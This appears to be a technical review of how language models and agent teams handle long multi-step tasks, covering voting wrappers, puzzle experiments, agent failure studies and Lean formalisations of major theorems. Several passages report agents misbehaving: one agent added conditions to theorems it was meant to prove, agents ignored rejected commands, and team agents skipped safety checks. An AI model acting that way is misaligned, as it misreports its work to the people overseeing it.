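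The evidence for such a ceiling is weak. The training experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters, and the reasoning models ran at medium effort, so they might have completed more steps at a higher setting. The theory also doesn't predict the limit of 19 to 31 steps. Guo and colleagues calculate that attention can carry far more information than the puzzles require, and they then estimate the growth in errors from the test results themselves. They measured attention becoming more spread out, but this accounts for only about 11% of that growth, and they did not separately measure the process that would have to explain the rest.

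The models had to find the right swaps as well as keep track of them, so the experiment mixes planning with execution. When researchers supply the plan, models can go much further. GPT-5 added up more than 2,000 numbers in one answer. In He and colleagues' experiments, small transformers trained to write down the result of each rearrangement followed lists of up to 128. These tasks differ from the swapping puzzles, but the results are evidence against a general limit of about 30 steps.

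Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, makes a more general argument. He defines a model's decision advantage as the probability that the correct conclusion is true, given the model's internal state, minus the probability that it is false. He assumes that noise at every step reduces the difference between being on the right track and being on the wrong one by at least a fixed proportion. The advantage after L steps then satisfies

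ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀ × η^L,

where ρ₀ is the advantage at the start and η is the proportion that survives each step, which is less than 1. If 99% survives each step, an advantage of 0.9 will fall to 0.1 within about 219 steps.

The mathematics is simple, but the conclusion depends on the assumption, which Liao says he has not derived. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it unchanged a thousand tokens later, so it need not lose information at every step. The theorem also excludes backtracking, which reasoning models use routinely. In one of Liao's experiments, success becomes exponentially less likely as the task gets longer, but the agent has to guess an exact sequence of actions without feedback. This shows that blind guessing fails on long tasks, but it isn't evidence about a model that follows a known plan.

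Liao recommends dividing long reasoning into short segments and consolidating the results between them. If errors do build up, this is reasonable whether or not his theorem is true.

### Handing steps to code

Guo and colleagues recommend that models leave exact, repetitive steps to a program. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, models with access to a solver got 76% to 94% right, compared with 17% to 42% for models that reasoned in writing. The solver helped on shorter puzzles too. The remaining failures came from mistakes in passing information between the model and the solver, such as copying errors.

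This comparison exaggerates how much a program can help with execution alone, because the solver also found the solution. Lawsen's test better separates finding a solution from carrying it out. The models wrote a method for the Tower of Hanoi, which an ordinary computer could then have followed to make all 32,767 moves without a mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues object that letting models use such tools would defeat the purpose of their experiment. They compare it to letting a student use software for the integrals in a mathematics exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. This is a fair reason to keep programs out of a test of the model, but it matters much less to someone who only wants the puzzle solved. For that person, a model that writes a program when appropriate may be more useful than one that can make thousands of moves by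 hand.

Sinha and colleagues point out that not every step can be turned into code, and a model also has to be reliable to call the right tools. In their example of booking a flight, a program can compare departure times and add baggage fees for any number of flights. It can also store the results so the model doesn't have to keep track of them. But the model still has to judge what the reviews say about each airline, and a program can't easily detect when the model has misread one.

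## Can single-step calls and voting remove the errors?

When a wrapper can't hand a step to a program, it can call the model several times for the same step and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method with a small model to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Reasoning models had failed at about 8 disks when they wrote out the whole solution. But in March 2026, other researchers reported that the same approach failed on a puzzle with fewer than 200 moves.

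### One call for each move

The system, called MAKER, handles each move as follows.

1. The wrapper sends the model the rules, a method for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with its move and the position that results. The wrapper discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or not in the required form.
3. The wrapper collects replies until one answer has three more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly.
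4. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The prompt's method is to move the smallest disk clockwise to the next peg if the previous move did not involve that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. This suits isolated calls because the previous move and the current position are enough to determine the next move. With the usual recursive method, the model also has to track which part of the stack it is moving. That may be one reason Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when it tried to solve the puzzle a few moves at a time. It also had no voting to correct its mistakes.

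Isolating each step should prevent self-conditioning, because a model that receives no record of earlier moves can't be misled by a history of its own errors. Meyerson and colleagues found that step accuracy hardly changed as they added disks to the puzzle, but when models wrote the whole solution in one answer, the risk of error per move seemed to depend on the puzzle's size.

The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model. They had tested several models on a sample of moves and estimated what the full puzzle would cost with each, based on its accuracy, output length and token prices. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes and GPT-4.1 nano cost less per token, but GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest expected total cost of the commercial models, saving thousands of dollars. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but the service that ran it was less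 reliable.

With at least three votes per move, the solution took more than 3.1 million calls. The wrapper can collect the votes for a move in parallel, but it can't start the next move until it has the result. At one second per move, the puzzle would take 12 days.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer leads by k votes. If the right answer wins, it has n + k votes and the wrong one has n, for some number n. Any particular sequence of votes like this has probability

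p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n.

Swapping every vote in the sequence makes the wrong answer win instead, with probability

p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k).

The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has a partner like this, so the right answer is also (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall. One of the two must eventually win, which gives

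chance that voting picks the right answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

| Accuracy of one reply | After voting, k = 3 | After voting, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 99.86% | 99.999998% |
| 60% | 77% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% | 4% |

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, voting gets each step right 99.86% of the time, but the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 25%. Raising k to 8 gives about a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

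The required lead, k, grows slowly with the length of the task. For a 95% chance of success at p = 0.9, k has to be 5 for a thousand steps, 8 for a million and 11 for a billion. A lead of 8 takes about 10 votes per step on average. A more accurate model needs fewer votes. At 99.9% accuracy, k = 3 gives a 99.9% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle.

The same formula shows that voting can make errors more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time, voting with a lead of k = 3 lowers its chance of getting the step right to about 23%, and a larger lead lowers it further. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that in ordinary majority votes, if any wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the right answer wins approaches zero as the number of votes grows.

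Voting can still pick the right answer when the model is right less than half the time, because wrong votes may be split between several answers. If each call has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 20% chance of giving each of three wrong ones, the right answer usually wins. The formula for a single rival describes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

### One move per call or several?

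MAKER splits the puzzle as finely as possible. Meyerson and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each call had to produce m moves. A reply is then completely right with probability p^m. Wrong replies can go wrong in many different places, so they rarely match each other, and the wrapper has to collect more replies before any answer gets far enough ahead. The expected cost of the whole task is roughly

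c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of producing one move in a reply and s is the number of moves in the task.

If step accuracy is 90%, asking for 10 moves per call instead of one multiplies the cost by about 2.6, and asking for 100 multiplies it by about 34,000. At 99.9%, 10 moves per call add less than 1% and 100 add about 10%. The formula treats a call for 10 moves as 10 times as expensive as a call for one, even though every call repeats the same rules and instructions. A very accurate model might be cheaper to run with several moves per call.

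This calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a reply. If accuracy falls as the reply gets longer, shorter calls have a further advantage. The best step size therefore depends on the model, and Meyerson and colleagues' results don't show that one move per call is always best.

### When the same step fails repeatedly

Voting works best when errors are independent, so that a mistake in one reply doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong both times, which at first suggested that its errors were independent. But a sample of that size can easily miss a problem that affects only a few moves in a million.

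The full run contained such moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. Both votes were wrong considerably more often when the wrapper accepted very long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones.

Discarding those replies reduced the number of double failures. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model failed to apply the rule against moving a disk from underneath another, listed three legal moves where there should have been one, and contradicted itself repeatedly until it reached the 2,048-token limit used at the time.

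Besides checking formatting, the filter rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Some of MAKER's error correction therefore came from an ordinary program written with knowledge of the puzzle.

The system nearly failed on one move. At step 10,241, the model often wrongly treated disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer won only after 18 votes had been cast. It led by exactly three at that point, so it had at most 10 votes, and at least eight were wrong.

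The model wrote disk 13 at the start of the peg's list in some wrong replies and at the end in others. The wrapper required exact matches, so it counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes. If all the wrong votes had matched, the right answer would not yet have won. Meyerson and colleagues drew more replies afterwards and found that the right answer's lead kept growing, but they couldn't explain why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

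### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

In the Tower of Hanoi, such steps were rare enough for voting to overcome them. *LEAD*, by Pushkin and Abbé, tested the approach on Checkers Jumping, one of the puzzles in the Apple study. A row has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The player must swap the two colours. Checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour into it. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 143 for n = 11 and 195 for n = 13.

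As in MAKER, each call received a position and a detailed method, and returned one move and the new position. Errors clustered on a few hard steps. On some of these, the model was wrong more than half the time, so voting tended to select a wrong answer.

Models usually chose the right move but wrote down the resulting position incorrectly. When a checker joined a long block of the same colour, OpenAI's o4-mini often left one checker out of the block, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. In 50 attempts at one of its hardest steps, o4-mini gave only two different answers, so all the wrong votes went to the same answer instead of being split as they had been at step 10,241.

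Strict splitting also makes such a mistake permanent. The next call receives a row with a checker missing and has no earlier position to compare it with. The model can follow its instructions perfectly from then on and still fail. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle. Both versions with voting required a lead of three.

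| Model and puzzle size | One move per call | One move per call, with voting | Look-ahead, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Voting raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 4% to 96% at size 16 but didn't help at size 15. The smaller puzzle has 33 fewer moves, so length can't explain the difference, but a few hard steps can. Voting can make the whole run succeed if the model is more likely to be right than wrong at every step, but a single step that it usually gets wrong can make the run fail.

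A wrapper might still be able to repair these mistakes without more context. Leaving out or adding a checker changes the length of the row, which a simple program could detect. If the wrapper rejected rows of the wrong length, as MAKER rejected positions with missing disks, the remaining votes would be much more likely to be right. This would work because the number of checkers never changes, but many tasks have no such simple test.

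*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes MAKER's voting, which relies on repeated random samples, from checks that can establish an answer with certainty. A vote can only show which answer the model gives most often.

### Looking a few moves ahead

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy has each call predict the next eight moves and positions instead of one. The call at the following step also predicts eight, so its predictions overlap with the earlier ones. When the wrapper decides a step, it counts predictions made a few moves earlier as well as those made from the current position.

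This helps because a model may be more likely to get a step right when the call starts a few moves before it. At size 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when the call started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Adding predictions from the calls that started earlier to the vote can turn a tie into a clear majority for the right answer.

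With look-ahead, o4-mini could solve puzzles up to size 13, whereas strict splitting was reliable only up to size 11. Its success rate with look-ahead was higher at size 13 than at size 12, which again suggests that where the hard steps occur matters more than the number of moves.

Predicting further ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on average but more accurate on the hardest steps. This is a good tradeoff when the wrapper uses voting. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on 193 of the 195 moves at size 13 and 40% accurate on the other two. Its average accuracy is 98.4%, but with k = 3 it has only about a 5% chance of finishing without an error. A model that is 97% accurate on every move has a lower average accuracy but a 99% chance of finishing without an error.

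Average step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether voting will work. A random sample of moves was enough to estimate MAKER's cost because nearly all the moves were about equally hard. A similar sample from Checkers Jumping could miss the few steps that decide the outcome.

There is also a limit to how many moves ahead a model can usefully predict. The accuracy of o4-mini's predictions fell noticeably from the first move to the eighth. GPT-5.2's stayed accurate if the first one was right, which suggests that stronger models can benefit from longer calls. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 also did better when it wrote a longer run of moves in one context, periodically restarting from the position it had reached, than with strict splitting. Extra context may do more good than harm for a model that can carry out many moves reliably.

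### Can a wrapper recognise a hard step?

A model that is wrong 90% of the time reaches a lead of three votes just as quickly as one that is right 90% of the time, so a wrapper can't rely on closely divided votes to identify the hard steps that need extra attention.

The same problem occurs outside puzzles. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Majority voting hurt performance on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. Using how much the answers agreed to decide when to vote changed overall accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points, because agreement didn't reliably indicate that an answer was right.

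Voting can worsen a model's checking as well as its answers. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), gpt-oss-20B, which had looked like the cheapest model for MAKER, judged steps in mathematical solutions that the researchers had altered. On one measure, voting lowered its score from 76% to 32%. The paper concludes that voting helps when a model has learned the right rule but sometimes misapplies it, and reinforces the error when the model consistently applies the wrong rule.

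A possible remedy is to vote across several models, since they might fail on different steps. In Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that the pattern of errors differed more between models than between repeated runs of the same model. If one model consistently gets a step wrong, the right answer from the others could then win the vote.

Models don't always differ in ways that help voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often failed to select the right answer.

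Letting a second model overrule the vote has a similar weakness. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates the wrong answers an intervention corrects from the right answers it spoils. On competition mathematics, adding another model could improve a weaker model's results, but the comparisons didn't show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone. Combining models is most promising when they are similarly accurate and make different mistakes.

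### Who supplied the steps?

Both puzzle studies tested whether models could carry out a method they were given. People decided what counted as a step, described the position in a form that contained everything the next call needed, and wrote the method into the prompt. For Checkers Jumping, the prompt also listed the losing patterns to avoid and explained how to check for them. In its statement *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant, the company behind MAKER, likewise describes the system as executing a known plan.

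Models might have supplied some of this themselves, since the method in MAKER's prompt was the one they suggested most often when Meyerson and colleagues didn't provide one. But the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a published solution, so this is weak evidence about whether a model could find suitable steps for an unfamiliar problem.

Exact matching also limits the kinds of steps that voting can handle. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so correct answers may not match. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting among five attempts added only 2 percentage points on a set of programming problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions. Its own method relies on the results of running the code. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though that judgement could introduce new errors.

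They also tried a version of MAKER in which the model decided how to split the problem. GPT-4.1 mini proposed several ways to divide a multiplication problem into two smaller ones and combine their answers, then chose the best proposal by a vote across further calls. The system repeated this on the smaller problems, up to a fixed depth, and also chose solutions by vote. Accuracy rose as the researchers required more votes, reaching 100% on problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% on those with two six-digit numbers.

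This is early evidence that voting can help with planning as well as execution. Multiplication is a favourable case, though, because it has well-known ways to be split and each part has one exact answer. If most of a model's proposed splits leave out the same necessary step, the split that wins the vote will probably leave it out too.

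## Do agents that divide up real work finish it?

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses what to do next. In the puzzle experiments, people defined the steps and supplied the method, but an agent doing real work often has to make its own plan and revise it when something goes wrong. In 2026, teams of agents completed two of the largest computer-checked proofs ever written. On paid freelance projects, the best agent matched a human professional less than half the time.

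### Where long tasks go wrong

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer in stages to see where agents break down. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted moves didn't count. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. To lengthen a task, they either added steps that the agent couldn't skip or combined several tasks into one.

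The researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew, success held steady or fell slowly, then dropped sharply. As with the Tower of Hanoi, the risk of failure was therefore not constant. The drop came earlier in the website and robot tasks than in the operating-system and database tasks.

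A language model then read the records of failed runs and sorted the failures into seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent carries on as if it had worked. |
| Instruction | A robot has to put a block in a bowl of a different colour, but chooses a matching bowl. |
| Planning error | An agent deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data. |
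| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it. |
| Memory limitation | Notices about who owns which files drop out of the context during a long session. |
| Catastrophic forgetting | A user says never to touch the payments data. The instruction is still in the context, but the agent later proposes a change to it. |
| False assumption | An agent assumes that every table has a column for the creation date. |

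The first four categories, which concern how a run unfolds, accounted for 72.5% of the failures. The last three, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's design, accounted for 27.5%.

They conclude that planning and memory failures become the main kinds of failure as tasks get longer, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix them. The overall shares don't establish this. The 72.5% includes misread instructions and unnoticed error messages as well as bad plans, and it combines tasks of all lengths. Both models are also much weaker than current ones, so the results can't show what a stronger model would do.

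The labels are fairly reliable, though the check was small. Two experts' labels for 40 failed runs had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The agreement score between the judging model's labels and one expert's was 0.84.

### What other tests found

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agents and grouped more than 60 named types of error into six clusters:

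- mistakes in calling tools, such as inventing a missing detail instead of asking for it
- plans that break some of the user's constraints
- worse performance as the context fills up
- poor coordination between agents
- unsafe actions in response to malicious or unclear instructions
- tests that don't measure what they claim to measure.

One of the planning tests asked for a travel itinerary that met many constraints. GPT-4 met all of them in 0.6% of its plans, although it did much better on each constraint separately. A 60% chance of meeting each of ten independent constraints would give about the same result. Stronger reasoning models raised the success rate to about 10%. Adding outside programs that checked and criticised the plans to such models raised it to about 65%.

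Another study found that neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved the results of ten leading agents. One reason was that the agents often couldn't tell which of their attempts had succeeded, and extra attempts are much more useful when the successful ones can be identified.

Longer histories also lowered success rates. In one study of web agents, they fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came in the middle of a long interaction. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still in the context.

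Albayaydh and colleagues don't treat these failures as permanent. On WebArena, a collection of website tasks, agents' reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly 18 months. People complete about 78% of the tasks. Many of the failure rates in the review also come from models that developers have since replaced.

### What a proof checker does

In mathematics, a program can check whether an agent has finished a sub-task. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Translating a proof into such a language is called formalisation.

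Suppose an agent has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It could split this into two smaller statements: that n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Lean can check that the original statement follows from these two before anyone has proved either of them. Other agents can then prove each one separately, and Lean checks those proofs too.

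This catches mistakes in solving the sub-tasks and in combining their results, but a bad split can still waste time. If the agent had instead proposed that n² and n are both always even, Lean would have accepted that the original statement follows, because the sum of two even numbers is even. But both smaller statements are false, so no agent could prove them.

A reliable checker also keeps mistakes in long tasks out of the result, though wrong attempts still take time. Without one, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right would leave about 30 mistakes in a project with 29,500 steps. If an agent succeeds only once in ten independent attempts, a checker lets it retry until it succeeds, which takes ten tries on average, whereas voting on its answers could easily pick a wrong one.

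Lean doesn't check whether a statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a researcher reports that an agent added extra conditions to some of the theorems it was supposed to prove. A theorem with more conditions covers fewer cases and can be easier to prove. The researcher noticed only by rereading the agent's work.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

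Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It contains about 13 million lines of Lean.

The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

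1. An agent wrote a mathematical statement and posted it as a "card".
2. Other agents usually checked that the statement was true before anyone tried to prove it.
3. An agent proved the statement or split it into smaller ones, each with its own card. Lean checked the proof of each card using only the statements of the cards directly below it.
4. A shared graph recorded which cards depended on which others, so agents could see what still needed a proof.

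The graph served partly as a memory, because an agent could learn what to do next by looking at it instead of reading or remembering everything the others had done. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files also let many agents work at once.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, shows why the agents needed to check statements as well as proofs. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma (a smaller result for use in a larger proof). Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about, before anyone had spent time on a proof that relied on the lemma.

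The agents also revised their plans. They had estimated that one difficult step would take weeks, but an agent finished it in 2 hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. In another case, an agent realised that a lemma expected to take a few days depended on a theorem expected to take months.

People wrote none of the mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally suggested priorities. The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects, so they didn't have to discover the overall route. Their planning mainly involved turning a known proof into 29,511 statements that Lean could check.

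Two cards that relied on each other could each pass a separate check without either being proved, so the team recompiled all the cards outside the platform and built them into a single project. One outside program confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and a second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof.

### A second attempt with 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment that reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct the work. One lead agent split up the job and assigned parts to 999 helpers. They shared code with ordinary tools and used a database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

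The team took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long as the first, using a third as many output tokens. The agents had a newer model and a considerable head start, since their instructions included the theorem, the definitions they needed, 47 lemmas from the earlier project and 59 intermediate statements. The result shows that a specialised platform isn't essential, but it doesn't show how well the team could have found the intermediate statements unaided.

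During the run, the wrapper sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. Anthropic's user guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes advice for when the model stops before finishing. For a long project, a wrapper may therefore need to keep agents working as well as divide up the work.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have found every kind of finite simple group fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

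In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Axiom had given the agents an initial plan that set out 108 milestones and linked them to statements from 139 papers and books. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, calls this plan the Agent Blueprint.

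The plan needed revision because the published proof contained mistakes. Most were minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions, but the project had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team had to find an alternative route. The project also produced a new result in group theory.

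When a puzzle comes with a correct plan, a checker only has to catch mistakes in execution. Here, trying to formalise each step also revealed errors in the plan. An agent that accepted the published argument without checking it could have carried out the plan perfectly and still not proved the theorem.

### Work without a proof checker

Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

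In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) reports that in October 2026 its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks from its own researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depended on the type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

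Both sets of results measure whether agents finish a job, not how well they divide it up. Researchers may also give agents the tasks that seem most suitable, so OpenAI's figures don't describe research as a whole.

### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures a model's horizon in human working time instead of steps. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour may itself take more or less than an hour, and may not reliably finish shorter tasks.

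Albayaydh and colleagues summarise METR's 2025 results, in which the best models completed nearly all tasks that took people less than about 4 minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours. The 50% horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

These results roughly fit the constant-risk formula for step horizons, with human working time in place of the number of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

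0.5^(t/h).

If h is one hour, the predicted success rate is about 95% for a 4-minute task and 6% for a 4-hour task, and the 80% horizon is only about 19 minutes. The 80% horizon is more useful for someone who needs a dependable assistant, though it still allows one failure in five.

If OpenAI's tasks took three hours on average, the same formula roughly converts the rise from 23% to 46% into a 50% horizon that grew from about 1.4 to 2.7 hours in seven months. That is close to METR's doubling time, but the agreement could be a coincidence, since OpenAI's tasks differed from METR's and their mix may have changed.

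### Who checks when everyone can?

Adding agents to a team can help catch mistakes, but each agent may also leave the checking to others, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that this explained much of why teams of agents acted less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams did less checking, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on.

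Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as the safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish the safety requirements. Both remedies clarify who should check the work or what to check for.

Conflicting loyalties can make teamwork harder still. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the shared budget. Stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the group food orders.

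These problems don't arise in the same way when one agent calls another for a specific job. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents can work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as equals with no clear hierarchy. The Fermat project combined the two arrangements. Agents worked in parallel and reviewed each other's statements, but each card specified exactly what its proof had to establish.

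### Is checking the explanation?

Mathematics and freelance work may differ because dividing up a task works reliably when something can check each part. The travel plans fit this explanation, since outside checks improved them far more than stronger reasoning did. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) also found that the benefits of teamwork depend on clear feedback.

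Park and colleagues had agents work on the same problem and share discoveries in a common folder. In one task, a team of four had to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. The team's program was 1,957 bytes with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 2,461 bytes for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately. The agents could measure size and accuracy at any time, so they could tell when a change was an improvement. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress or not enough computing power.

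But the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed even though the agents already had Lean, because they lost track of what they had done and what remained. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, but the agents still have to decide which statement to prove next.

OpenAI's results also fit poorly with the idea that agents' success depends mainly on how easy the work is to check. Engineers can test code by running it, whereas it is less obvious how to check whether an agent has monitored a training run well. Yet agents did much worse at the coding than at the monitoring, perhaps because the code has to work with many other parts of a large system, or because the available tests miss important mistakes.

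The Remote Labor Index shows that agents can also improve quickly without a formal checker for each part. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. Better models may make fewer mistakes and be better at judging their own work.

Feedback also has to affect what the agent does next. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the computer rejected a command, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. An agent on Prove2Me could also misread an error message, but the platform would not mark the card as proved until Lean had accepted a proof.

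Even a perfect checker improves only the qualities of the work that it checks. Anthropic asked Claude to assess the finished Fermat proof, and Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. An update to Lean and its main mathematical library required changes to 26% of the proof files. Many of the famous theorems in the proof appear only in the restricted form it needed, so mathematicians can't easily reuse them.

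Lean accepted all of this because the proofs were correct. Isolation helped many agents work at once, but it also meant they often proved the same thing again. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, thinks we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), Buzzard and six other experts welcome AI's contribution but warn that a badly coordinated rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.
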